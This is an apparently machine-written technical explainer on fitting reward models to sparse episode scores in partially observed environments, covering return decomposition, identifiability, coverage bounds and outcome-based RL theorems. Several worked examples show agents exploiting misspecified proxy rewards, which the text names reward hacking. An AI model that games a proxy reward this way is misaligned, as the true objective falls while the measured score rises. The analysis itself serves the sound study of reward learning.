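# Learning a reward model from sparse scalar rewards in partially observed environments

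## The setting: one number, late, from a world seen in part

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, which returns a number, the reward, that measures success. Introductions usually start with the easy case, where a reward arrives after every action and the agent can observe everything that matters. Many tasks lack both features. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of designing a molecule, where nobody can evaluate the target property until all the modifications are complete. A robot in a building can observe only part of its environment, because its camera shows only one room.

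A common response is to fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward, and use its predictions to train or steer the agent. The model can make a prediction at every step, even when the real reward is unavailable, and producing many predictions takes little compute. But the predictions can be wrong, and the agent then optimizes for their errors too.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

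*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent keeps an internal state that summarizes what it has observed so far. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that maps this internal state to an action. The environment changes in response and emits a new observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. The true reward is the scalar that the environment actually gives along the way, and it defines the task.

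An episode is one run of the loop from start to finish. Its horizon, H, is the number of steps, and its trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions. The return is the sum of the true rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which makes the agent prefer early success, but Murphy notes that a task with a known horizon does not need one.

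A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. The extreme case is an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the episode, which then equals the return. A process reward scores each step. The difference matters for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps caused a later reward. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, measure the length of credit assignment by counting the steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode of T steps, the count for the first action is T, because whichever action is taken first, it earns nothing before then.

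The environment has a state, the full set of facts that determine what happens next. If each observation reveals the state, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), and a good policy needs only the current observation. If observations reveal only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the best action can depend on the history, meaning every observation and action so far. Murphy gives the example of an agent that sees a door in a maze. Many locations look like that, and each may call for a different action.

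### The corridor task

A small task illustrates the problem. A light shows green or red, with equal probability, for one step. Ten identical corridor steps follow, where the agent can only walk forward. At step 12, the agent is at a junction and turns left or right. It receives a reward of 1 if the turn matches the light (left for green, right for red) and 0 otherwise. No other step gives a reward. The horizon is 12, and the reward is an outcome reward.

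Two episodes can end with the same observation (the junction) and the same action (left) but have different rewards, 1 if the light at the start was green and 0 if it was red. No function of only the last observation and action can therefore predict the reward. If the agent turns at random, the best prediction such a function can make is 1/2 for either turn. A function that also takes the first observation can predict the reward exactly, since green-left and red-right give 1 while green-right and red-left give 0.

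A policy that ignores the light has the same problem. If it turns left with probability p, its average reward is p in the half of episodes where the light is green and 1 − p in the half where it is red. Its expected return is therefore ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. An agent that remembers the light can get a reward of 1 in every episode.

Ni and colleagues define the reward memory length of a task as the smallest number n such that the last n observations, with the actions between them, predict the expected reward as well as the full history does. This length is at most 1 in a fully observed task, and it is 12, the whole episode, in the corridor task. They also prove that some optimal policy needs a memory no longer than the larger of the reward memory length and the corresponding length for predicting the next observation. A task therefore requires a long memory only if predicting the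 reward or the next observation does, and in the corridor task the requirement comes from the reward.

The simplest remedy for partial observability in Murphy's survey is to treat the last k observations as if they were the state. In the corridor, this works only if k is at least 12. With k = 11, the window no longer includes the light, so the agent has to guess. The exact remedy is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Computing it is intractable in general but trivial in the corridor, because the probability of "green" becomes 1 or 0 at the first step and stays there.

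The hard part is learning which information to keep, not storing it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how much information recurrent networks carried after learning to imitate an expert in corridors of 5 to 80 cells. With a two-way cue, every network that met the criterion for success carried between 1.0 and 1.5 bits through the corridor, against a theoretical minimum of one, and nothing after the junction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, Bakker attributed the difficulty to discovering the correlation between a piece of information and the much later moment when it becomes relevant, with distracting observations in between.

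Bakker's 2001 paper also introduced this kind of maze to research on memory in reinforcement learning. The original has a "road sign" at the start, a reward of 4 for the right turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and corridors of 5 to 70 cells. An agent with a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network built to hold information over long gaps, succeeded in all ten runs at every length up to 50. The maze is still used. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes it with a hallway of length 10, and *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes a version with the scoring above, where the agent receives 1 or 0 only at the end.

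The corridor task doesn't test long credit assignment, because the only real choice comes at the last step and is rewarded immediately. Ni and colleagues built two mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue at the start. In the active maze, it must first step left, away from the goal, to read the cue, and that step affects the reward only at the end of the episode. Agents built on a small transformer were much better at remembering the cue than at learning to fetch it. They solved the passive maze at memory lengths up to 1,500 steps but failed the active maze at 250.

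### Reward, reward model and value function

The true reward, the reward model and the value function are easy to confuse. The true reward comes from the environment. A reward model is a learned function that predicts the true reward from a state, a history or a trajectory. A value function gives the expected future return from a state (or, under partial observability, from a history) if the agent follows a given policy.

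The table shows one episode of the corridor task, in which the light is green and the agent turns left. Both value columns give the expected return from each step onward, before the agent turns.

| Step | Observation | True reward | Value if the agent always matches the light | Value if the agent turns at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green light | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 2–11 | corridor | 0 | 1 | ½ |
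| 12 | junction | 1 (after turning left) | 1 | ½ |

A perfect reward model reproduces the third column. It outputs 0 throughout the corridor, even for an agent that is certain to succeed, because the environment gives no reward there. The value function is already 1 at the first step for a competent agent and ½ for a random one. These values differ even when the episode and rewards are the same, because value depends on what the agent will do next.

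The Q-function is like the value function but also fixes the next action. At the junction after a green light, it is 1 for left and 0 for right. The advantage is the Q-function minus the value, or how much better an action is than the policy's average action. For the agent that turns at random, the advantage after green is +½ for left and −½ for right. The Q-function and the expected reward differ greatly at step 5, but they are equal at the final step because no steps follow it. This is probably one source of the confusion.

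When the policy improves, its old value function is out of date. A reward model should remain correct because the task has not changed, but only if the model's inputs determine the reward. For example, suppose a model's only inputs are the last observation and action. If it is fit to episodes from an agent that turns at random, it predicts ½ for both turns. If the agent always matches the light, it predicts 1 for both turns. The environment is the same in both cases, so the model's output depends on the policy that gathered the data, just as a value function would.

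### What agents use a reward model for

The most direct use of a reward model is to provide a denser training signal. Ren and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent gathers episodes, fits per-step rewards whose sum should match each episode's score, trains its policy on those rewards with any standard algorithm, and gathers new episodes with the improved policy. Fitting the rewards this way is called return decomposition, and it is usually done by least squares. The reward model's output is then a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes in place of the true reward.

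Other agents need a reward model because they train on simulated trajectories. They learn a world model, which predicts future states, and use it to generate the trajectories. The environment does not score these trajectories, so the reward model has to. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) point out in *DreamSmooth* that DreamerV3, a widely used agent of this type, uses real experience to train only the world model and the reward model. Its value function learns only from predicted rewards, and its policy learns from the value function, so a reward that the model fails to predict cannot affect the policy.

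An agent can also use a reward model to plan when it chooses actions. TD-MPC, which Lee and colleagues compare with DreamerV3, simulates candidate action sequences a short way ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses its Q-function to estimate the return after that. Errors in the reward model therefore affect which sequence scores highest, even though TD-MPC learns its Q-function from real rewards.

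Finally, a reward model can stand in for a true reward that the agent no longer receives. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, describe a robot that waters house plants and gets feedback from its owner. The robot should keep watering properly when the owner is away. Formally, the environment generates a reward at every step, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent receives it. The agent's goal still includes the rewards it doesn't receive. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes the same point with a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task doesn't change, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The agent in the corridor receives its reward but lacks part of the state, whereas the robot may know the state of every plant and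 lack the reward.

### Where the difficulties come from

A thousand episodes of the corridor task contain 12,000 steps but only 1,000 scores. Ren and colleagues call return decomposition ill-posed because, with far fewer labels than steps, many assignments of per-step reward fit the scores equally well, and some of them are useless for guiding a policy. In longer tasks with an unskilled agent, most of the scores may also be zero, which leaves even less to learn from.

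The causes of the reward may be hidden. In the light example, a model without access to step 1 cannot recover the cause with any amount of data. Real tasks are often less clear-cut. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated robot that earns a large reward when a block first touches a bin, but the camera does not show that moment clearly. Giving the model the whole history solves the problem in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two possible observations and two actions at each of 12 steps, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, trajectories. Ren and colleagues note that in the worst case an agent would have to enumerate every possible trajectory to recover the reward function. Learning is therefore feasible only when the reward has a simpler structure that the model can find.

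The agent also uses the model outside its training data, because optimizing a reward model is meant to change the policy, and a changed policy reaches situations that the old one did not. Suppose again that all the episodes come from an agent that always matches the light. Every score is 1, so a model that outputs 1 for everything fits perfectly, even if its input is the entire history. An agent that optimizes this model has no reason to prefer one turn over the other. If it settles on always turning left, its return falls from 1 to ½ while the predicted return stays at 1. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning a return far below the best achievable. It identifies the shift in distribution during policy optimization as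 the main source of this mismatch. It also proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but the error may have to be very low. Reward hacking is when optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

### Why human preferences are a different case

The term "reward model" is best known from chatbot training, where people compare two answers to the same prompt and developers fit a model that gives the preferred answer the higher score. The comparisons are evidence about what people want, and nobody ever observes the true reward as a number. In the setting here, the environment provides the reward as a number, and that number defines the task. An agent can therefore test its model's prediction for green-right by turning right after a green light, as long as the reward is still available.

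The inputs also differ. A chatbot's reward model usually receives the full prompt and answer, which is most of the information the human judge had. A reward model in a partially observed environment may not receive the fact that determined the score, and it has to infer from a single number which of many steps earned that score. Disagreement between judges is a central problem with preference data but does not arise in the corridor. In both settings, it is dangerous to optimize against a reward model beyond its training data, and results about this danger can carry over from one setting to the other.

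## What a reward model fitted to episode scores represents

### The least-squares loss and its minimizer

Suppose an agent has stored a set D of episodes, each with its trajectory τ and its return R(τ). A reward model r̂ assigns a number to every state and action. The usual way to fit it is to minimize

L(r̂) = average over τ in D of ( R(τ) − [r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H)] )²

which is the squared gap between the episode's return and the sum of the predicted per-step rewards. Ren and colleagues credit this form to Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, who treat it as ordinary linear regression. Count how often each state–action pair occurs in an episode and write the counts as a vector d. The expected return is then the product d · r, where r lists the unknown rewards, so each episode supplies one noisy linear equation.

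To see what the fit converges to, let x be everything the model receives about an episode and let m be its predicted return. Among the episodes that share this x, the average squared error is

Var(R | x) + (E[R | x] − m)².

Only the second term depends on m, and it is zero when m equals the mean. A flexible model with enough data therefore predicts the conditional mean, which is the average return of the episodes in D that give the model the same input. The per-step form restricts the total to a sum of terms that each depend on one step. The minimizer is then the sum of this kind that is closest to the conditional mean, on average over D.

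The restriction already matters in the corridor task. If the agent turns at random, the four combinations of light and turn are equally common. A model without memory has one number for each colour of light and one for each turn, and it predicts an episode's return by adding the two that apply. Its predictions for green-left and red-right therefore add up to the same amount as its predictions for green-right and red-left, whereas the true returns add up to 2 and 0. The best fit predicts a return of 0.5 for every episode, with a squared error of 0.25. If the model places that amount on the last step, it predicts a reward of 0.5 for either turn.

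A model that remembers the light fits exactly the same data with a loss of zero.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a mean

A model may predict 0.5 because the reward is always 0.5, because it is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability, or because it is 0 or 1 but fully determined by something outside the model's inputs, as in the corridor. The remaining mean squared error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the other two. It therefore cannot distinguish a random reward from one with a hidden cause, even though memory would help only with the hidden cause.

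Some models predict a probability for each possible reward. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives the world-model agent Dreamer 3 (DreamerV3) such an output, called the symexp two-hot head. The network outputs a probability for each of a set of bins, placed at reward values from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), where symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1). The bins are dense near 0 and extend to about ±485 million. The training target for an observed reward is "two-hot", meaning that only the two nearest bins get weight, and the closer one gets more. If two neighbouring bins were at 0 and 1, a reward of 0.25 would put a weight of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and it is lowest when the network's output matches the average target for each input.

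The agent still needs a single number to learn from, so Dreamer 3 averages the bin positions, weighted by their probabilities. The average of a two-hot target equals the reward it encodes, so a perfectly fitted head returns the same conditional mean that least squares would. Without memory, a two-hot head in the corridor would put half its probability near 0 and half near 1, and output 0.5.

The two-hot head changes how training behaves. Hafner and colleagues note that a squared loss can diverge when targets are large, whereas the size of the cross-entropy gradient does not depend on the scale of the rewards. For other outputs they use a simpler remedy, compressing the target with symlog (the inverse of symexp) and then applying a squared loss. When rewards are random, this remedy generally does not predict their mean. If the reward is 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, the mean is 500, but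 averaging the compressed values and expanding the result gives √1,001 − 1, or about 31. The two-hot head avoids this bias, and Hafner and colleagues reserve it for "potentially noisy targets, such as rewards or returns".

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which keeps the same head and trains its policy on simulated trajectories to maximize the rewards that the head predicts. In both versions the head learns from the reward recorded at each step, not from episode totals, so it never has to divide a score among steps. Both agents also have memory, through a recurrent state in Dreamer 3 and a transformer in Dreamer 4. In the corridor, that memory would let them connect the turn with the light.

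*Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) tested a world-model agent on Atari games, simulated control tasks and the game Craftax, and found that predicting rewards and returns by classification instead of regression significantly improved performance. The reason is less clear. *Discrete Codebook World Models* (2025) lists candidate explanations for a similar finding about value functions: cross-entropy accounts for uncertainty during training, a categorical output can represent several separate peaks, or learning in discrete spaces may be more efficient. Dreamer's policy receives only the average of the predicted distribution, so a gain in performance is not evidence that the agent uses the predicted spread when it acts.

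### Gaussian models of the per-step reward

*Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) models uncertainty in how the return is split across steps. It gives each step's reward a normal distribution, with a mean and standard deviation σ that depend on the state and action, and chooses the parameters that make the observed returns most likely. For a prediction error e, this means minimizing ln σ + e²/(2σ²), up to a constant. The method reduces to least squares if σ is fixed. If σ is free, the minimum is at σ = |e|, so the estimated uncertainty is higher where the model fits badly.

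Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, replace the separate distributions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. A kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two state–action pairs correlate, with a stronger correlation for closer pairs. *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* had already used Gaussian processes in 2019 to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones in e-learning and healthcare, although Xiao and Yu present their work as the first to use them for reward redistribution.

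The method needs a training target for every step, but each episode has only one score. Xiao and Yu use a leave-one-out target, which is the episode's return minus the model's predictions for all the other steps. A step's error is its target minus its own prediction. This equals the return minus *all* the predictions, so it is the same for every step in the episode, and the targets don't show which step caused it. Xiao and Yu describe the kernel as pooling the errors of related steps, but it only determines how much of the shared error is assigned to each step.

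For example, an episode might have three steps, the first two near-duplicates and the third unrelated to them. If the kernel variance and the noise variance are both 1, the update divides the shared error e by a matrix that combines the kernel and the noise, which gives e/3 to each of the duplicates and e/2 to the third step. Least squares would give all three the same. The kernel assumes that similar steps have similar rewards. This is sensible for a running robot, whose rewards change smoothly with its position and speed, and Xiao and Yu report better learning than with earlier methods on four simulated robot tasks. The assumption about which splits are plausible is still built into the model rather than learned from the data.

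### Why the scores do not fix the per-step rewards

Efroni and colleagues point out that an episode's total reward does not generally determine its individual rewards. More episodes help only if they differ in ways that separate those rewards. For example, if every logged episode has two steps, with true rewards of 0 and then 1, a model that predicts 5 and then −4 fits every episode perfectly. Adding any number to the prediction for step one and subtracting it from the prediction for step two leaves every total unchanged, so the loss does not change either.

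If the agent can stop after step one, its predicted return under the model is 5 for stopping and 1 for continuing. It therefore stops and receives a true return of 0.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to tell when this kind of ambiguity is harmful. Often several reward functions fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy. One well-known family of harmless changes is potential shaping, which assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The paper's definition requires Φ to be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends. The shift by c is potential shaping with Φ = c in the state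 between the two steps. It is harmless while the agent has to continue, because that state is not terminal. Once the agent can stop there, Φ would have to be zero in that state, so the shift no longer meets the definition.

*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves that two partially observed environments (POMDPs) have the same optimal policies if their observations behave identically and every trajectory has the same total reward in both, even if the rewards arrive at different times. An agent can therefore learn from rewards that arrive earlier than the real ones without changing which policies are optimal.

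The theorem requires equal totals on every trajectory, but fitting a model ensures this at best for the trajectories in D. The theorem also concerns undiscounted totals, whereas an agent that discounts later rewards values a total of 1 differently depending on when the rewards arrive. This is why potential shaping includes the factor γ.

### The key and the lamp

In the two-step example, the agent needed an option that no logged episode contained. The same failure can occur when the agent repeats something it has often done. Suppose a room contains a key and a lamp. The agent can pick up the key once, which earns 1, and can touch the lamp any number of times, which earns nothing. In every logged episode, the agent either took the key and touched the lamp once, for a return of 1, or did neither, for a return of 0.

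The model assigns a weight k to the key and a weight l to each touch of the lamp. It fits episodes with neither object whatever the weights are, and it fits the others whenever k + l = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, but they give different rewards to any behaviour that involves one object without the other.

| Weights (key, lamp) | Predicted return: key and lamp once each | Predicted return: key only | Predicted return: lamp ten times |
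|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (the true rewards) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | ½ | 5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, −2 | 1 | 3 | −20 |

An agent that optimizes the even split ignores the key if fetching it takes time away from the lamp. Touching the lamp ten times gives it a proxy return of 5 and a true return of 0. Testing on held-out logged episodes would not reveal the problem, because every row of the table predicts those episodes without error.

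Common methods also favour the even split. Efroni and colleagues add a ridge term to the regression, a penalty on the size of the weights that makes the solution unique. For n episodes that contain both objects, a penalty of strength λ gives k = l = n/(2n + λ), which approaches ½ as n grows. Ren and colleagues' randomized return decomposition penalizes variation among an episode's predicted rewards, which also favours an even split. Xiao and Yu's kernel gives the two steps equal shares of the error if they are equally unlike the rest of the episode. Here an even split gives half of the credit to an object that has no effect, although it is a reasonable choice when nothing else is known.

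No method could do better with these episodes alone, because a room in which only the lamp mattered would have produced the same data. Xiao and Yu mention a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues that fits a causal model of the rewards and has a proof of identifiability, meaning that the data determine the answer. Any such proof must assume something that rules out rooms like this one.

However, a reward model can represent how uncertain its estimates are. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if beliefs about the rewards form a Gaussian process, they still do after the agent observes a sum of rewards. It also proves that the difference in return between two policies then has a normal distribution that the agent can compute. Suppose k and l, the rewards for touching the two objects, start as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance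 1, and the agent learns that they sum to 1. Each then has mean ½ and variance ½, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated. The predicted return is 1 with no uncertainty for touching each object once, and 5 with a standard deviation of about 7 for touching the lamp ten times.

An agent with these beliefs could avoid the lamp policy because it is too uncertain, or try it once to find out. An agent that ignores the uncertainty compares only the means, 5 and 1. Xiao and Yu's algorithm does the same, because it trains the policy on the mean and uses the uncertainty only while fitting the model.

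A simpler safeguard works if the true score is still available. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains conversational agents on a single verified outcome per conversation. It rewards each turn with the change in a potential that is zero at the start and at the end, with no discounting. These changes sum to zero over the conversation, so the final turn receives the true outcome minus the credit already given, and the total reward always equals the true outcome. In the room with the lamp, ten touches would earn 5 and the last step would receive −5, for a total of 0. The safeguard needs a real score for every training episode, so it can't be used with simulated trajectories.

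### The data change as the policy improves

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) states the general problem in terms of two errors. The first is the gap between predicted and true totals on trajectories from the policy that collected the data, which least squares minimizes. The second, which is the one that matters, is the gap between predicted and true expected return for the policy the agent will adopt after optimizing the model. In the room, the first error is 0 and the second is 5. How large the second can become depends on coverage, which is how well the data include what the new policy does.

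Refitting the model on new episodes, as in the cycle that Ren and colleagues describe, can correct the weights. If the agent mistakenly touches the lamp ten times and receives a return of 0, that episode adds the equation 10l = 0, which together with k + l = 1 leaves only the true weights. This requires the environment to score the new episode, so an agent that learns from a fixed dataset or no longer receives the true reward never obtains that equation.

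Refitting also doesn't help when the model's inputs are insufficient. In the corridor, a memoryless model's prediction depends on the policy that gathered the data, and refitting only averages over the policies. If D contains 1,000 episodes of random turning and 1,000 from a later policy that matches the light 90 per cent of the time, the conditional mean for either turn is 0.7. This is neither policy's mean score, and it still gives the agent no reason to choose left over right.

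Statisticians call this confounding because a hidden variable, the light, influences both the action and the reward. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) finds that, in logged data, the reward distribution the agent needs contains terms that depend on the policy that collected the data. The paper rewrites that distribution using only observable quantities, but this requires past and present observations to carry enough information about the hidden state. In the corridor, the first observation carries all of that information, so a model meets this requirement if it receives the full history, but not if it receives only the observation at the junction.

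## Theorems on learning from one score per episode

In the room with the key and the lamp, no number of logged episodes could distinguish the key's contribution to the score from the lamp's. When the data are more varied, several theorems give the number of scored episodes an agent needs to learn an ε-optimal policy, which is one whose expected return is at most ε below the best achievable. The theorems count episodes, not computing time, and they assume the agent observes the full state. In the corridor task, the state at the junction would therefore have to include the colour of the light.

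Two early analyses were Efroni and colleagues' regression and *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, by Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021). In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) place both among the works that assume a well-structured reward, usually a linear one. With a linear reward, as in Efroni and colleagues' regression, the agent has to learn only one weight for each known feature of a trajectory, however many trajectories are possible. More recent theorems rely on coverage instead of linearity.

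### Two measures of coverage

Suppose one policy collected the data and the agent wants to predict the return of a new one. Jia and colleagues compare two coefficients that measure how well the data cover the new policy:

- The trajectory coefficient, C_traj, is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, between a trajectory's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one.
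- The state–action coefficient, C_sa, is the largest such ratio over all steps and all state–action pairs.

Larger values mean worse coverage. Either coefficient is infinite if the new policy does something the old one never did, such as touching the lamp a second time.

C_traj can be much larger than C_sa. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, with one state per step and two actions, and the old policy chooses between the actions uniformly at random. If the new policy always takes one particular action at each step, it takes that action twice as often as the old policy, so C_sa is 2. The old policy produces the new policy's whole trajectory with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so C_traj is about a million.

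C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because it pools all the trajectories that pass through the same state and action. This benefit disappears if the agent can reach each state in only one way. Jia and colleagues note that this happens in language models, where the state is the text so far and the last state contains the whole trajectory. It also happens when an agent handles partial observability by treating its entire history as the state. In the 20-step chain, using the history as the state would raise C_sa from 2 to about a million. In the corridor task, C_sa would stay at 2 because the agent makes only one real choice.

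### Least squares works when coverage is good

Jia and colleagues fit a reward model by least squares to n independent episodes from one policy. They assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is among N candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model's error in the expected return of any policy is then at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(N/δ) / n ).

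To get the error below ε, the agent needs on the order of H³ · C_sa · log(N/δ) / ε² episodes. Doubling the horizon H multiplies this by 8 if coverage stays the same. An agent that received a reward at every step would still need about C_sa/ε² episodes in the worst case, so the lack of per-step rewards increases the number of episodes by at most a polynomial factor in H. A more obvious argument would have put C_traj in the bound and made the increase exponential. The constants in the proof are large (one of them is 7,425), so the theorem is useful for seeing how the number of episodes grows but not for estimating how many a real task takes.

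Let f be the model's error at each step. Least squares makes the total of f small on the logged episodes, but errors that cancel there may not cancel under a new policy, as in the two-step example where the agent could stop early. The paper's main technical result, the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma, limits this:

average of f(τ)² under the new policy ≤ constant · H³ · C_sa · average of f(τ)² under the old policy,

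where f(τ) is the total error on a trajectory.

To see why, fix a state s that the old policy visits often. Given s, the errors before it and the errors after it are independent, because the state contains everything that matters for the future. If the sum of the errors before s varied from episode to episode, the errors after s could not reliably offset that variation, and the totals would vary too. Since the totals are close to zero, the errors before s must nearly always add up to the same number, c(s), and the errors after it to −c(s). The error on a single step from s to s′ is therefore close to c(s′) − c(s). When these errors are added along any path through such states, the c terms cancel, so the total error is close to zero even if the old policy never took that path. The old policy rarely visits states for which this fails, and the new policy visits them at most C_sa times as often.

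The remaining errors are therefore nearly potential shaping, with c as the potential, and so almost harmless. This protection did not apply in the two-step example because no logged episode stopped.

An agent also has to choose a policy, and optimization tends to select one whose reward the model overestimates. A simple procedure fits the model to half of the data, uses it to label every step in the other half with a reward, and passes the result to any standard algorithm for fixed datasets. Jia and colleagues prove that this works, but only if the data cover every policy the algorithm might return.

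They relax this requirement with pessimism. The agent keeps all the models that fit the data about equally well, rates each policy by the lowest return any of them predicts, and picks the policy with the highest rating. The data then only have to cover the best policy. In the room with the lamp, the four pairs of weights in the earlier table all predict a return of 1 for touching each object once, but their lowest prediction is 0 for taking only the key and −20 for touching the lamp ten times. A pessimistic agent with these four models touches each object once and earns 1, the true maximum, although it still cannot identify which object matters.

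When people only compare pairs of trajectories, the bound is still polynomial in the horizon, but it grows exponentially with the range of the returns.

### Advantages can serve as process rewards, but Q-functions can mislead

If an agent can restart the environment from intermediate states, it can also get per-step numbers by letting a fixed policy μ finish the episode from each state and action and averaging the scores. This estimates μ's Q-function and value function, not the true reward. Jia and colleagues prove that μ's advantage function can replace the true reward without changing the best policy, but that using μ's Q-function sometimes changes it.

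The counterexample has two steps. The first action leads to state B or state C and earns no reward. In B, the good action earns 1 and the bad action 0. In C, the good action earns 2/3 and the bad action 1/2. The policy μ goes to B and takes the bad action in either state, so its return is 0. The table shows the return from going to B or C and then taking the good action.

| Route | True return | Sum of μ's Q-values | Sum of μ's advantages |
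|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through C | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values goes to C and loses 1/3, because the sum includes C's reward twice, once when the agent heads for C and again when it acts there. The advantage avoids this by subtracting the value of the current state at each step, so the 1/2 that the agent gains by entering C is subtracted when it acts there.

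The expected sum of μ's advantages over a new policy's episodes equals the new policy's return minus μ's return. Since μ's return is the same for every policy considered, ranking policies by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by return, even if μ is a poor policy. Language-model training commonly uses approximate Q-functions as process rewards instead, which Jia and colleagues call theoretically incorrect. The guarantee for estimated advantages also depends on coverage and requires data that cover every policy.

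### An agent that collects its own data

An agent that starts without a dataset has to find varied episodes itself. Chen and colleagues measure how hard this is by the coverability, C_cov, the coverage coefficient of the best possible dataset. It is the smallest C for which some distribution over states and actions at each step covers every policy under consideration with a coefficient of at most C. Coverability depends on the environment but not on the reward. In the 20-step chain it is 2, because random actions cover every policy with a coefficient of 2.

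In each round, the algorithm optimistically chooses a value function and a reward model together. It maximizes the return they predict from the start of an episode, minus one penalty for the reward model's squared error on the scores so far and another for inconsistency between the value function and the reward model. They are consistent if the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The agent then runs H episodes. In each, it follows the new policy for a different number of steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, which helps separate the contributions of individual steps.

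With returns between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy within about C_cov · d · H³ / ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the function classes. These classes must be able to represent the true reward and the relevant value functions. The bound is within about a factor of H of the bound for a comparable algorithm that receives per-step rewards.

The joint search takes a lot of computation, but a simpler version is enough in a deterministic environment. There, the reward for a step equals the best achievable return from taking the action minus the best achievable return from the next state, so the agent can fit one value function directly to the scores without a separate reward model.

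### Fitting the reward first can trap the learner

Fitting the reward model first and then exploring using its predictions, much as in the usual cycle of return decomposition, is simpler but can fail however many episodes the agent runs. Chen and colleagues give an example with two steps and one state at each step, where only the action at step 2 matters.

| | Step 1, either action | Step 2, left | Step 2, right | Total with left | Total with right |
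|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the agent goes right, both rows predict its score exactly. If the fit returns the wrong model, right looks better, so the agent keeps going right and never sees a score that contradicts the model. Optimism about values does not help once the agent has settled on the fitted rewards, because in this construction, whenever a value function that ranks left higher is still a candidate, so is one that ranks right higher and predicts a higher return. The agent loses only 0.01 per episode, but this loss does not shrink with more episodes.

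The joint search avoids getting stuck because it also considers the true rewards, which fit the data just as well and predict a score of 0.40. The agent tries left, receives 0.40 instead of the 0.38 that the wrong model predicted, and rules that model out. Refitting worked in the room with the lamp because the mistaken policy's score differed from the model's prediction, but here the two match exactly, so refitting doesn't correct the model.

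### A two-step problem that only per-step rewards make easy

Like good coverage, a simple form of reward can make a problem easier, because an agent may learn the reward without trying everything. Chen and colleagues show that this advantage can disappear when the agent sees only the total reward for each episode.

In their construction, the agent first chooses a direction a, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, from a finite but exponentially large set. The next state is that same direction, and the action at step 2 has no effect. A hidden direction v from the same set determines the rewards. Let x be the inner product of a and v, which is 1 if they are equal and at most 2/3 otherwise. The expected rewards are

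- step 1: (1 + x + bonus)/3, where the bonus is 1/3 if a = v and 0 otherwise
- step 2: (1 − x)/3

x cancels in the sum of the two rewards. The expected return is 2/3 for every direction except v, where it is 7/9. A score therefore doesn't show how close a wrong guess was to v, and the agent has to search the set. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a policy within 0.1 of the best takes a number of episodes exponential in d. With per-step rewards, the reward at step 2 reveals x on average, so the agent can estimate v in about d²/ε² episodes.

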